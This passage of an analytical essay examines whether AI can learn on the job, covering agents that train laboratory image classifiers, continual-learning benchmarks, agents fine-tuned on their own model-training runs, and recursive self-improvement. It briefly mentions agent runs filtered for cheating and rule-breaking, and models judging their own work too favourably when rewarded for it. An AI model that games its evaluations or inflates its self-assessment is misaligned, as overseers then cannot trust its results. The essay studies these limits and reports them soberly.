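4. Building a custom training pipeline for each task costs more than it returns.

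Patel concludes that AI can't automate a whole job until it can learn at work roughly as people do, an ability researchers call continual learning. He expected AI companies to release something under that name in 2026, but thought matching human learning might take another five to ten years.

The first premise is partly a matter of degree. Patel's claim that people do a hundred such things a day is only an impression. He accepts in a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that much office work is common to many firms. A developer can train a model on a common task once and spread the cost over billions of uses, even if the training is wasteful. Reading the date on an invoice is a common task, while choosing the account code that a particular office uses is a local one. The argument applies only to local tasks, and nobody seems to have measured how much of any job they make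 up.

The second premise holds up better, although people need more training than it suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that many employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years. But most of that investment goes into general skills. A trained biologist who joins a new laboratory can probably learn in an afternoon what macrophages look like on its slides. An agent built on a pretrained model also starts with general knowledge, so the fair comparison is how many extra examples the person and the agent each need.

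Automation mainly attacks the fourth premise. It can do so only if agents can build working models from laboratory data.

### Agents that build models for laboratory images

Early results were poor. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) gave agents 20 challenges from medical-imaging competitions, where they had to prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts.

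The closest test of Patel's example is *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (Moris and Orlando, August 2026), which used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 to build models for four medical-imaging tasks. One task was to tell abnormally dividing cells from normally dividing ones, which takes a similar kind of judgement to telling a macrophage from a lookalike.

The agent started with 8,626 labelled training examples. It reviewed published methods, wrote the code and proposed experiments, usually changing one thing at a time. A researcher reviewed each stage and launched the experiments but did not have to change the modelling code. Over 30 experiments, the validation score, an average of the F1 scores for the two classes, rose from 0.757 to 0.855. The final model scored 0.847 on slides kept out of training.

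The model did worse on the abnormal cells alone, with an F1 score of 0.746. If it misses abnormal cells about as often as it raises false alarms, it finds about three quarters of them, and about a quarter of the cells it flags are normal. The model could help a biologist decide where to look first, but it is too inaccurate to replace her judgement.

The project took seven days of elapsed time from the first training run to the final model, but Moris and Orlando do not report how many hours the researcher worked. They ran each experiment with only one random seed and did not compare the results with those of an engineer who had the same computing budget. On the two tasks from one of the other competitions, the agent's models placed sixth of 15 teams, so agents can now do much better than the 2025 results suggested, at least with a person supervising.

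Patel argued that each laboratory would need its own model. In this test, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across scanners, so one model worked fairly well on varied equipment. But the researchers split the training and test data by slide, not by scanner, and the training data probably included slides from most of the scanners. A laboratory whose scanner wasn't in the training data could get worse results.

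Other evidence on biological data is mixed. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested teams of agents on 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks and found imaging the hardest area. Phylo, which sells an agent for biologists, claims better results in *AI agents build AI biology models* (2026). In one demonstration, its agent trained a model to predict where in a cell a protein belongs, and accuracy across ten locations rose from 12% to 71.7%. These are the company's own figures, and none of its demonstrations classified microscope images. Most of the model's failures were in three rare classes, which made up less than 3% of the training data. A laboratory that looks for rare cells would have the same problem.

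Training isn't always necessary. *GenCellAgent* (2025) describes an agent that outlines cells with existing tools and improves by remembering earlier attempts. General vision models can also classify some images without extra training, but their results vary widely. In *Large Language Model Agents Enable Autonomous Design and Image Analysis* (2025), one small model scored nearly 0.95 on images of tiny wells, and another scored about 0.55. The laboratory should therefore test a few general models on its own cells before it labels hundreds of them.

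### What one slide classifier would take

Suppose no general model is good enough, so the laboratory has an agent train one. No study appears to have measured how long this work takes, so all the figures below are assumptions. Two biologists each label the same 600 ambiguous dots independently, spending half a minute per dot, and disagree on 15% of them. They retrain the model three times in the first year because stains and equipment change.

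| Work | Assumption | Experts' time in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| First labels | 600 dots, two biologists | 10 hours |
| Settling disagreements | 90 dots, both biologists, one minute each | 3 hours |
| Describing the task and reviewing errors | – | 4 hours |
| Three retraining rounds | 100 new dots a round, labelled the same way, and 50 minutes of review | 9 hours |
| Spot checks | 10 dots a week | 4 hours |
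| Total | | 30 hours |

The laboratory also pays for six training runs, three at the start and one in each later round. At $55 a run, the estimate used earlier for the support desk, they cost $330 in total, about the same as four hours of a biologist's time at $80 an hour.

If the finished model classifies 80% of the ambiguous dots and passes the rest to a biologist, the laboratory saves 0.8 × 0.5 minutes × 52 weeks, or about 21 minutes a year, for each ambiguous dot it receives per week. The next table shows how many dots it must receive each week to recover its costs in the first year.

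| Case | Ambiguous dots needed per week |
|---|---|
| An engineer also spends 64 hours on building and retraining, at $100 an hour | 330 |
| An agent does the engineering | 100 |
| Agents and GPUs are free | 88 |
| An agent does the engineering but needs 8,626 labels | 600 |

On these assumptions, the agent cuts the necessary volume by more than two thirds. Patel's fourth premise would then fail for a laboratory with 200 dots a week, though it would have held if an engineer had to do the work. As with the support desk, even cheaper agents would change little, and the number of labels matters far more.

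This approach looks much less promising for a whole job. If a biologist's work included a hundred tasks like this one, training and maintaining the models would take about 3,000 hours of expert time in the first year, which is more than a single person works in a year. Teaching a new colleague the same tasks might take two hours each, or 200 hours in total.

The laboratory could shrink this gap by collecting labels during ordinary work. If the biologists already record a decision for each dot, the model can learn from those records, leaving about 11 hours of specification, review and spot checks per task. A hundred tasks would still take about 1,100 hours. The records would also contain only one opinion per dot, so the laboratory would not know how often its experts disagree.

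### What automation leaves to people

Somebody has to notice that a task needs a model. Rank and colleagues gave their agents the name of a benchmark, and Moris and Orlando gave theirs a labelled dataset. At work, the first sign of a problem may be that a biologist keeps correcting the same mistake on slides from one supplier. An agent with access to those corrections could suggest training a model, as Pioneer's agent does when it groups logged failures, but it can't do this for mistakes that nobody records.

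Much work also has no agreed answer to train on. Two experts can settle whether a dot is a macrophage, but they may never agree on whether an unexpected result deserves another experiment. Even when a right answer exists, an agent may be unable to tell whether it has found it. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 image analyses from published biological studies. The agents did well on routine two-dimensional images. On some tasks with three-dimensional images or images taken over time, none scored above 0.19 out of 1, and detailed instructions from experts did not close the gap.

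Scores varied more between repeated runs of one agent than between different agents. Without the published answers, neither the time an agent spent nor a language model's rating of its methods distinguished correct runs from wrong ones. An agent that builds its own training loop needs a way to tell the two apart to know whether the loop is working.

Many small models also have to work together. Their errors compound like those in the three invoice fields, so a chain of ten models, each right 97% of the time, would be right only about 74% of the time. Mowshowitz suggests managing a specialised model like a junior employee who sends unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, with a second model to detect those cases. This limits errors as long as the detector works, but the detector also has to be tested.

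Separate models don't share what they learn, either. A biologist who hears that a new stain makes every cell look darker can apply this to all her judgements. With ten models, the laboratory may have to collect new examples and retrain each one. Frequent retraining is expensive even for a single model. If the laboratory had to retrain the slide classifier every month, it would need about 195 dots a week to recover its costs, almost twice as many as with three rounds a year.

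### How much AI systems learn from experience

If AI systems could learn from a colleague's explanation, most of these costs would disappear. The third premise is therefore the most important, and researchers have started to test it.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on sequences of related tasks in six areas, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. A system that remembers what it found should need fewer queries for later questions. Partway through, the researchers change the database, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

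They run each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once with a fresh start on every question, and calculate:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15 of the remaining 60 points, or 25%. This measure separates learning from general ability, since a more capable model would score higher in both runs.

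| System | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history kept in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history kept in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which keeps a list of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

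The third premise is too strong if it means that AI systems learn nothing at work, because the best system captured about a quarter of the possible improvement. The systems learned well on some tasks, with Claude Code gaining 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database. On a set of disease studies, however, the top-ranked system learned almost nothing, and the systems seemed to follow misleading correlations.

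Keeping the full history worked at least as well as the special memory systems. With the same model, ACE, which helped on financial labels in the earlier experiments, gained less than half as much as the full history and cost over three times as much. But histories can't grow forever, and these sequences contained only tens of tasks, whereas an employee accumulates experience for years.

The systems had particular trouble adapting to changes. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Parth Asawa describes systems that kept relying on their early conclusions about the database even after the researchers told them it had changed. A laboratory assistant with this fault would keep applying last month's rules to new slides. Asawa expects developers to fix many of these failures during 2026, and he reports that Anthropic's Fable model already did better than Opus and Sonnet when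 it managed its own memory. The scores above are therefore a lower limit on what newer systems can do.

### Learning that changes the weights

None of the systems in that test updated its model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that reinforcement learning could update them in much the way people learn at work. Mowshowitz quotes his reply to an earlier essay by Patel, from June 2025. He thinks people mostly notice, from a colleague's comment or the result itself, when something has gone well or badly, and adjust their behaviour. An AI system could adjust in a similar way by training on feedback and on its own judgement of the outcome.

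Greenblatt thinks current systems judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially when training rewards them for a favourable judgement, and learn less from each example. He sees both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also thinks an automated training loop would probably work for the podcast tasks Patel complained about, such as drafting in Patel's style, and that developers just haven't turned it into an easy-to-use product.

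This is a good answer to the claim that training and human learning are different in kind. It is less useful to the laboratory, because differences of degree determine how much expert time training takes. If a model needs 600 examples and a colleague needs 20, that time still determines whether training is worthwhile. Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that agents still have serious problems judging their own work.

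Researchers have built small systems in which a language model writes its own training data. In SEAL (2025), from a group at MIT, the model reads a passage, writes text about it and fine-tunes itself on that text. Reinforcement learning rewards the texts that most improve the updated model's answers. When answering questions without the passage, the model scored 33.5% after training on the passage itself and 47.0% after training on text from SEAL. However, the method needs questions with known answers to learn what to write, and after a series of updates the model forgot some of what it had learned earlier.

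Patel has moved closer to this approach. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he describes on-policy self-distillation. The model attempts a task without the record of an earlier work session, and training brings its predictions closer to those it would make with the record. This needs no labels or score, but the model must have drawn the right lessons during the session, which the systems in Asawa and colleagues' test often failed to do.

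The same essay proposes what Patel calls dreaming, where a model builds training environments for one user's work and practises in them. This is an automated training pipeline for local tasks, so he now objects mainly to pipelines that people have to build and to methods that need too much data. He calls the idea speculative because a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game. Weight updates in commercial products have so far relied on huge amounts of similar data. Patel's example is Cursor, a code editor whose suggestion model learns from over 400 million requests a day, all used to train it on the same task of predicting which edits programmers accept.

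Forecasts differ accordingly. In mid-2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a job's details and preferences as well as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028. He imagines it starting gradually, with developers fine-tuning models on new work data every week and later every day. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution in 2026. The June results were still well short of that.

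### Common skills and local ones

Another reply, from online discussion of these essays, is that human-like learning may be unnecessary. AI companies already look for valuable skills that their models lack, build training data and environments for those skills, and use these to train the next model. If agents automate this process, it could cover one job after another, even though each skill takes far more data than a person would need. It is unclear how much it would cost to do this for every major job, and how far automation would lower that cost.

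No good estimate of the cost appears to exist, but a rough one is possible. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says each skill requires hundreds of experts or more. Suppose 200 experts each spend a 40-hour week on one skill, at $100 an hour. That skill would cost $800,000, and 100,000 such skills would cost $80 billion. If agents cut the experts' time by 90%, the total would fall to $8 billion, and every customer could use the result. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since nobody knows how many separate skills the economy contains or how much training a model on some of them improves it at the rest.

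A company can't spread the cost of local tasks so widely, but these tasks may have more in common than Patel's first premise implies. If fifty laboratories have trained macrophage models, the next laboratory could start from a model already trained on many stains and scanners, and might need 50 labels instead of 600. If everything else stayed the same, including the retraining rounds, the laboratory's experts would spend about 18 hours in the first year instead of 30.

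Patel also expects the first thousand AI consultants that learn from their work to learn a great deal, and the next thousand much less. If he is right, AI systems would soon know most of what there is to learn at a new workplace, which weakens his claim that local tasks have to be learned afresh each time. They would still need to learn facts specific to one office, such as how it codes a taxi fare, but a clerk can usually explain those in a sentence.

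## Training agents to become better at training models

An agent could also learn from experience how to train models. Researchers can record its training runs, keep the good ones and use them to fine-tune the large model that drives the agent. To measure the improvement, they compare the small target models the agent trains before the fine-tuning with those it trains afterward.

Each recording contains what the agent wrote, such as plans, code and commands, and what the computer returned. SFT computes the training loss only on the agent's text. The computer's output stays in the context so that the model learns to respond to it.

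The choice of recordings greatly affects the results. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned the open model GLM-4.6 on recordings of the model's own work. Its average score over five tests rose slightly, from 0.405 to 0.421, when the training used only recordings that passed a quality check, but fell to 0.205 when it used unchecked ones.

Selecting whole runs as training data is imprecise. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in a manual check of 20 failed runs, at most 24% of the steps were classed as mistakes. Successful runs contain mistakes too, so some researchers select parts of runs instead. For example, *MLExpert* (2026) describes training a machine-learning engineering agent on segments of a teacher model's runs, chosen by the results of the solutions the teacher submitted.

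### RSI-Prime

Zheng and colleagues collected 350 runs, each on a different benchmark. The benchmarks fall into seven categories: mathematics and reasoning, code, tools and interaction, knowledge, information processing, language, and instruction following. Before each run, automatic checks confirmed that the prompts and metric matched the original benchmark, that the scorer marked known good and bad answers correctly, and that the software worked. A supervising program restarted runs that crashed or stopped early.

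The researchers then turned the recordings into training data in four steps.

1. They discarded any run that broke PostTrainBench's rules, according to four automatic judges, or that closed half the gap or less.
2. An annotating agent divided each recording into decisions, such as the choice of a dataset, and linked each one to the messages that explained it and carried it out. At least two of three checks had to approve the result.
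3. GLM-5.3, the model they were going to fine-tune, graded every decision three times. It judged whether the agent had read the evidence correctly, made a sensible choice given what it knew at the time, and carried out that choice properly. The majority grade counted.
4. During fine-tuning, they masked every message linked to a decision that had failed.

Masking leaves a message in the context but removes it from the loss:

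loss = −Σ mₜ log p(token t | earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 1 if the token belongs to a message whose linked decisions all passed, and 0 otherwise. The model can still read a mistake and learn from the repair that follows, but training doesn't make it more likely to repeat the mistake.

Many of the poor decisions were mundane. One agent waited for an evaluation that had never started, and another kept downloading a large package over a slow connection although the machine already had a copy. Only 7.6% of decisions counted as problematic, but masking removed 24% of the messages, because one problematic decision removes a whole message and more than half of the masked messages had no linked decision.

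Human reviewers audited 400 decisions and accepted 97.5% of the quality grades. They saw each grade and its justification first, so they may have agreed more readily than if they had graded the decisions themselves.

The next table shows how well GLM-5.3 trained Qwen3-4B before and after the fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Original GLM-5.3, average of three runs (range) | Fine-tuned on full recordings | Fine-tuned with poor decisions masked |
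|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 14.4% (13.3–16.7) | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 28.9% (27.2–30.8) | 32.1% | 33.9% |
| GSM8K | 83.7% (77.9–88.9) | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench | 23.6% (20.7–26.4) | 47.8% | 50.2% |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 38.5% (25.8–52.6) | 43.1% | 49.5% |
| HumanEval | 79.3% (78.7–79.9) | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| Overall | 36.56 | 45.61 | 48.24 |

The share of the gap closed rose from 46% to 66% with full recordings and to 72% with masking. Health advice and competition mathematics accounted for about 70% of the total gain. The fine-tuned agents scored far outside the original agent's range on both.

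Most of the improvement came from training on successful runs, and the benefit of masking is less certain. Judging by the spread of the original agent's runs, a single overall score has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the fine-tuned agents vary as much, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, close to the 2.6 points that masking added. Masking helped on all six benchmarks, which is some evidence of a real effect. Two other ways of masking, one based on failed commands and one on the importance of each step, scored 45.1 and 43.2, slightly worse than no masking.

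Zheng and colleagues disclose that the training data contains material related to HumanEval. This could inflate the HumanEval score, but that benchmark contributes only half a point of the 11.7-point overall gain. A bigger limitation is the use of a single target model, because an agent that has learned what works for Qwen3-4B may do less well with another model. People designed the collection, the filter and the grading scheme, and GLM-5.3 graded the decisions but did not manage its own training.

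### RSI-Dojo

An agent needs many different tasks to practise on, and preparing them by hand is slow. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues describe a system that builds these tasks from published research.

The system searches three years of papers from seven major conferences for new datasets and takes tasks from InspectAI, a platform for evaluating models. An agent checks that each candidate has usable data, finds the scoring code and gets it running. Of 547 candidates, 315 became working tasks.

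A further filter removed tasks that had unstable scores or were too easy or too hard to be useful for training. The filter kept a task only if GPT-5-mini beat the untrained Qwen3-4B by at least ten points and the two models did not both score above 80% or both below 20%. The 281 remaining tasks cover ten domains, the largest of which is general question answering at 32%.

Frontier models then worked on these tasks for up to five hours each. The researchers gave them the AutoTrainess procedures described earlier, plus warnings about common mistakes. In samples of 100 runs, the warnings reduced the number of runs with too little training data from 22 to 3 and raised the share worth keeping from 42% to 56%. The final set contained 324 runs that avoided the known mistakes, improved the target model and showed no sign of cheating.

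The researchers fine-tuned two open models on these sessions and tested them on PostTrainBench 1.1, which uses all four target models. They also tested them on PostTrainBench-Lite, a shorter version with 12 pairs of target model and benchmark and a five-hour limit. Lite scores are the percentage of the gap closed.

| Agent model | PostTrainBench 1.1 | Lite | Pairs with a completed training run |
|---|---|---|---|
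| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.72 | 0.56 | 10 of 28 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 16.46 | 15.71 | 24 of 28 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.08 | 5.80 | 15 of 28 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 29.95 | 53.29 | 28 of 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.21 | 44.02 | 28 of 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.80 | 52.96 | 28 of 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.52 | 56.37 | 28 of 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.36 | 62.92 | 28 of 28 |

Untrained target models score 7.53 on the full benchmark, so the original 9B agent was almost useless and the original 35B agent closed only 13% of the gap. After fine-tuning, the 35B agent closed 51%. Much of this gain came from greater reliability. The original agent often failed to write a working training script and improved the target model in 11 of 28 pairs, while the fine-tuned agent improved it in 26.

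About 35% of its completed training runs also improved on its best result so far, up from 25% before it was trained. That was higher than the rate for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at about 20%, but lower than for GLM-5.2, at 41%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 49%.

Gao and colleagues downloaded datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had used in published runs, so the agents they tested had less searching to do. They used the same setup for all eight agents in the table.

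Filtering the sessions for both good conduct and a good result seemed to help. The 35B agent scored 53.3 on Lite with both filters, 30.7 with only the conduct filter, and 26.1 with only the results filter. These scores are noisy, though. More than half of the lead over the conduct filter alone comes from function calling, and that part of the score is based on only three target models.

### Copying a stronger agent or going beyond it

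A model can improve a lot by training on recordings of a better agent. This is useful because a firm could run a cheap 35B model instead of an expensive frontier one, but the model may stop improving once it matches the agent it copied. Continued self-improvement requires it to surpass that agent.

Neither paper identifies the agents that made its recordings. If GLM-5.3 made the recordings in RSI-Prime, it improved by learning from its own best work, but if Fable 5.1 made them, GLM-5.3 was mostly copying a stronger agent. GLM-5.3 still trails Fable 5.1 by 5.4 points.

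Gao and colleagues state that their source models were weaker than GLM-5.2. Their fine-tuned 35B agent scored about the same as GLM-5.2, so it probably did better than its sources. Among the frontier models they tested, only GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored below GLM-5.2. If these were the sources, the agent beat them by a small margin of two to four points, and the researchers ran both GPT models on a medium reasoning setting.

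It is fairer to compare the student with the source's best result from several attempts than with the source's average, because even a clear lead over the average wouldn't prove that the student can do anything new. Suppose a source closes 60% of the gap in half its runs and 10% in the other half, for an average of 35%. A student that learned perfectly from the successful half would average 60% without ever beating the source's good runs.

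*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) reports this kind of comparison on a much smaller problem. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs that transform text, then trained on the ones that passed an automatic check. The trained model solved more problems than the original when each had eight attempts per problem, but in all four repetitions of the experiment, the original solved more with 64 attempts. Training made good answers more frequent but did not widen the range of problems the model could solve.

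This doesn't have to hold for every method. Strozzi cites work in which a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model never solved. Making good runs more frequent is also very useful when each attempt takes a lot of compute. An agent that trains models for ten hours at a time on one GPU would need 640 GPU-hours for 64 attempts.

An agent trained to copy recorded attempts also picks up the gaps in those recordings. In RSI-Dojo, attempts at hard mathematics rarely improved the target model, so the filter removed them. The fine-tuned 35B agent then scored zero on AIME in the Lite test. It was also weak at training models to write, because large gains there often depend on distillation from a bigger model and none of its recordings showed that method.

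### What happens in later rounds

Neither study ran a second round. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have their improved agent train its own successor. No published study appears to have done this, though several have repeated part of the process.

An agent can improve a target model over many rounds without getting better itself. In the *AutoMaster* experiments, the best results came in rounds two to four and beat the first round by 2.2 to 4.9 points, though some of that margin is luck from picking the best round. *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) describes a longer sequence. Starting from six labelled images, an agent labelled 4,194 more with its best mapping model, trained a new model on them and repeated the process. Over eight generations, the overlap between predicted and true areas rose from 56.7% to 61.9%. The agent wrote scripts that ran the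 last generation, but its own weights never changed.

Other experiments let the model choose its own training data. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had Qwen3-4B write small programs and predict what they would print. The programs it got wrong became training examples, with the real output as the answer. Each round used the latest model to find new examples, then trained a fresh LoRA from the original weights on all the examples collected so far.

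| Model | Training examples | Correct on a fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| Trained once, on examples found by the original | 2,100 | 14.6% |

Accuracy doubled, but the last row shows that most of the gain didn't need repeated rounds. The remaining difference of 2.1 points has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6. So there is good evidence that more checked data helped, but only weak evidence that better models found better data. When the original model could reason before answering, it scored at least 47.3%, far more than training achieved without reasoning.

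In a separate experiment closer to agent work, Schröder fine-tuned a 27B agent on its own experience for two generations. Neither generation beat the original agent in the only measurement made, but the original already solved about 90% of the tasks, leaving little room for improvement.

Strozzi also found gains in successive rounds, but they shrank as fewer unsolved problems remained. On the easier problems in one sequence, the share solved within eight attempts rose by 6.4 percentage points and then by 2.3.

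Developers of commercial models already repeat the cycle with outside help. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a computer-use agent whose failures in one round guide the data for the next, but updated teacher models and people supply new demonstrations. MiniMax reports in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) that its M2.7 model handles 30–50% of the daily work of improving the company's models, while people make the major decisions. It is hard to tell how much either developer's models would have improved without the outside help. Systems that keep the model's weights fixed and revise only the agent's instructions and tools, such as the one in *RSI-Opt* (2026), have also run for many generations.

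To produce agents that are better at training models, an agent would have to train another agent, which is harder than training a model to answer test questions. msr-spare's *msr-agentic-ptb-opus-max*, an unreviewed record of a run in August 2026, illustrates the difficulty. Claude Opus 5 had 100 hours to turn a 9B base model into a coding agent, and it modified the scaffold as well as the model. It first corrected a setting that had kept the base model from stopping at the end of its turn.

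| Share of software repairs solved | Standard scaffold | Opus 5's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with the corrected setting | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Model trained by Opus 5 | 13.2% | 20.8% |

Training improved the model's performance in the standard scaffold but worsened it in the new scaffold that Opus 5 submitted, so the untrained model with the new scaffold would have been a better submission. In msr-spare's *msr-agentic-ptb-opus-high*, a similar run that used reinforcement learning, the gain over 500 tasks was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

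Repetition could also make the data worse. *CUA-Master* (2026) lists three risks of training on self-generated data: the data covers a narrower range, errors accumulate, and new tasks become less novel. RSI-Dojo's missing mathematics examples show how the range could narrow. An agent that learns nothing about hard mathematics will produce few successful runs on it, so the next dataset may contain even fewer.

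### How to test a repeated loop

A direct test would start with an agent, A₀, that records its own training runs, selects the best and fine-tunes its own model on them to produce A₁. A₁ would then repeat the process to produce A₂. The test would exclude recordings and grades from any stronger model.

- **A₂ against A₁, on new tasks:** does a second round still help?
- **A₂ against a version trained on the same amount of data from A₀ alone:** does the improved agent produce better data, or does more data explain the gain?
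- **Successors trained by A₀ and by A₁ from the same starting model, with the same recordings and computing:** is the improved agent better at training agents, or only at training small models for tests?

The last comparison matters most for recursive self-improvement, but neither RSI-Prime nor RSI-Dojo includes anything like it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between repeating a fixed improvement procedure and revising the procedure.

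Each round of training has to be tested on new tasks. On Schröder's first test, made up of questions the original model had failed, one round of training raised the number of correct answers from 12 to between 92 and 131 out of 889, but the fresh test showed no clear gain. The test tasks also have to be chosen at random. In the reinforcement-learning run with Opus 5, an early gain of 3.5 points on the first 200 tasks shrank to 0.9 points on the full set, because the benchmark lists its tasks alphabetically and the first ones were not typical.

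The researchers would also need to run about seven full evaluations of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.6-point difference, given the variation between GLM-5.3's runs. For two agents, that would take 840 GPU-hours, or about $2,500 at $3 an hour, plus the cost of running the agents. The researchers should also repeat the fine-tuning, since a single A₂ might be unusually good or bad.

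Collecting new recordings would cost more. At RSI-Dojo's 56% retention rate, getting 324 usable sessions would take about 580 attempts and at most 2,900 GPU-hours, or around $8,700. Fine-tuning the agent's model and running it would add to the cost, but a second round with a 35B agent seems affordable for a well-funded research group.

Researchers should then compare each gain with the resources it required. If every round used the same resources and added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed twice the first. Starting from GLM-5.3's 36.56 and its first gain of 11.7 points, the score would level off at about 60, just below the official model's 61.23. Steady or growing gains would be much stronger evidence that the loop can sustain itself, but a test with a fixed maximum score would eventually be unable to measure them, so the tasks would have to get harder as the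 agents improved.

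## What partial automation implies for recursive self-improvement

Self-improvement is recursive only if the agent improves a system that does some of the work in the next round. Training a better invoice reader, for example, does not make the agent itself better.

| What the agent improves | Example | What the next round gains |
|---|---|---|
| A small specialist model | An invoice reader | Usually nothing, because the agent doesn't use it to train models |
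| Its own tools | The editor that the Darwin Gödel Machine built for itself | The same underlying model works with better tools |
| Its successor | The fine-tuned GLM-5.3 agent in RSI-Prime | A different and ideally better model does the work |

Claude Fable 5.1's high score on PostTrainBench is evidence of a skill that an agent would need to build its successor, but the small model it trained isn't used in later training runs. Better tools do help the agent with later work, but only as far as its underlying model can use them, a limit that a better successor could exceed.

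*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the feedback in recursive self-improvement can run through a whole research organisation, including its people, agents, automatic tests and computers, without any single program rewriting itself. It also cautions that improving one component doesn't necessarily make the system better at research in general.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no people. By the loosest definition, it has been under way for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest, an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor,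 and says this has not happened. A more useful question is how much agents speed up AI development by doing part of the work.

### How much partial automation speeds up the whole

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives a first answer:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original total time spent on the work that is now automated, and s is how many times faster that work has become. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 20 hours of fine-tuning and testing small models. If agents do that part ten times faster, it takes two hours and the project takes 82, which is about 1.22 times as fast. Even if that part took no time, the project would still take 80 hours, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.25 times.

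| Share automated | Speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 20 |

If agents do 20% of the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.22. Making them a hundred times faster raises it only to 1.25, whereas automating half of the work at the tenfold speed raises it to 1.82. The last increases in automation matter most, since going from 80% to 95% of the work nearly doubles the overall speed.

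The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but automation can add to it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law because human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code. Suppose writing code takes 20 of a project's 100 hours and reviewing it takes 10. If agents write code ten times faster but produce so much that review takes twice as long, the project takes 92 hours instead of 82, and the speed-up falls from 1.22 to 1.09.

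Anthropic has therefore started to automate review as well. In a retrospective test, its automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That would reduce the burden on people, but someone else would still have to find the rest.

Computing power is another limit. If a project spends 60 of its 100 days waiting for training runs, agents that do everything else instantly make it only 1.67 times as fast. This is a realistic concern because experiments use most of the computing in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Agents can ease the limit by shortening each run. If a run takes 11% less time, the same GPUs can do 12% more runs.

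Nobody knows how far extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of GPUs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing.

Amdahl's law can also understate the benefit, because it is applied only to work that people were already doing. When experiments take almost none of a researcher's time, ideas with a small chance of success become worth trying. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate below 3%. If each experiment had taken a person half an hour, the search would have required about nine weeks of work, and few researchers would have tried it.

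Anthropic reports similar cases in engineering. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's ordinary work.

Extra experiments bring diminishing returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it beats people on a small budget but falls behind on a large one. Running it twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already found most of the improvements it can find.

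### When the feedback would sustain itself

With a speed-up of 1.22, a year's progress takes about ten months. The pace then stays at that level unless the resulting models speed up the next round even more. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of computing.

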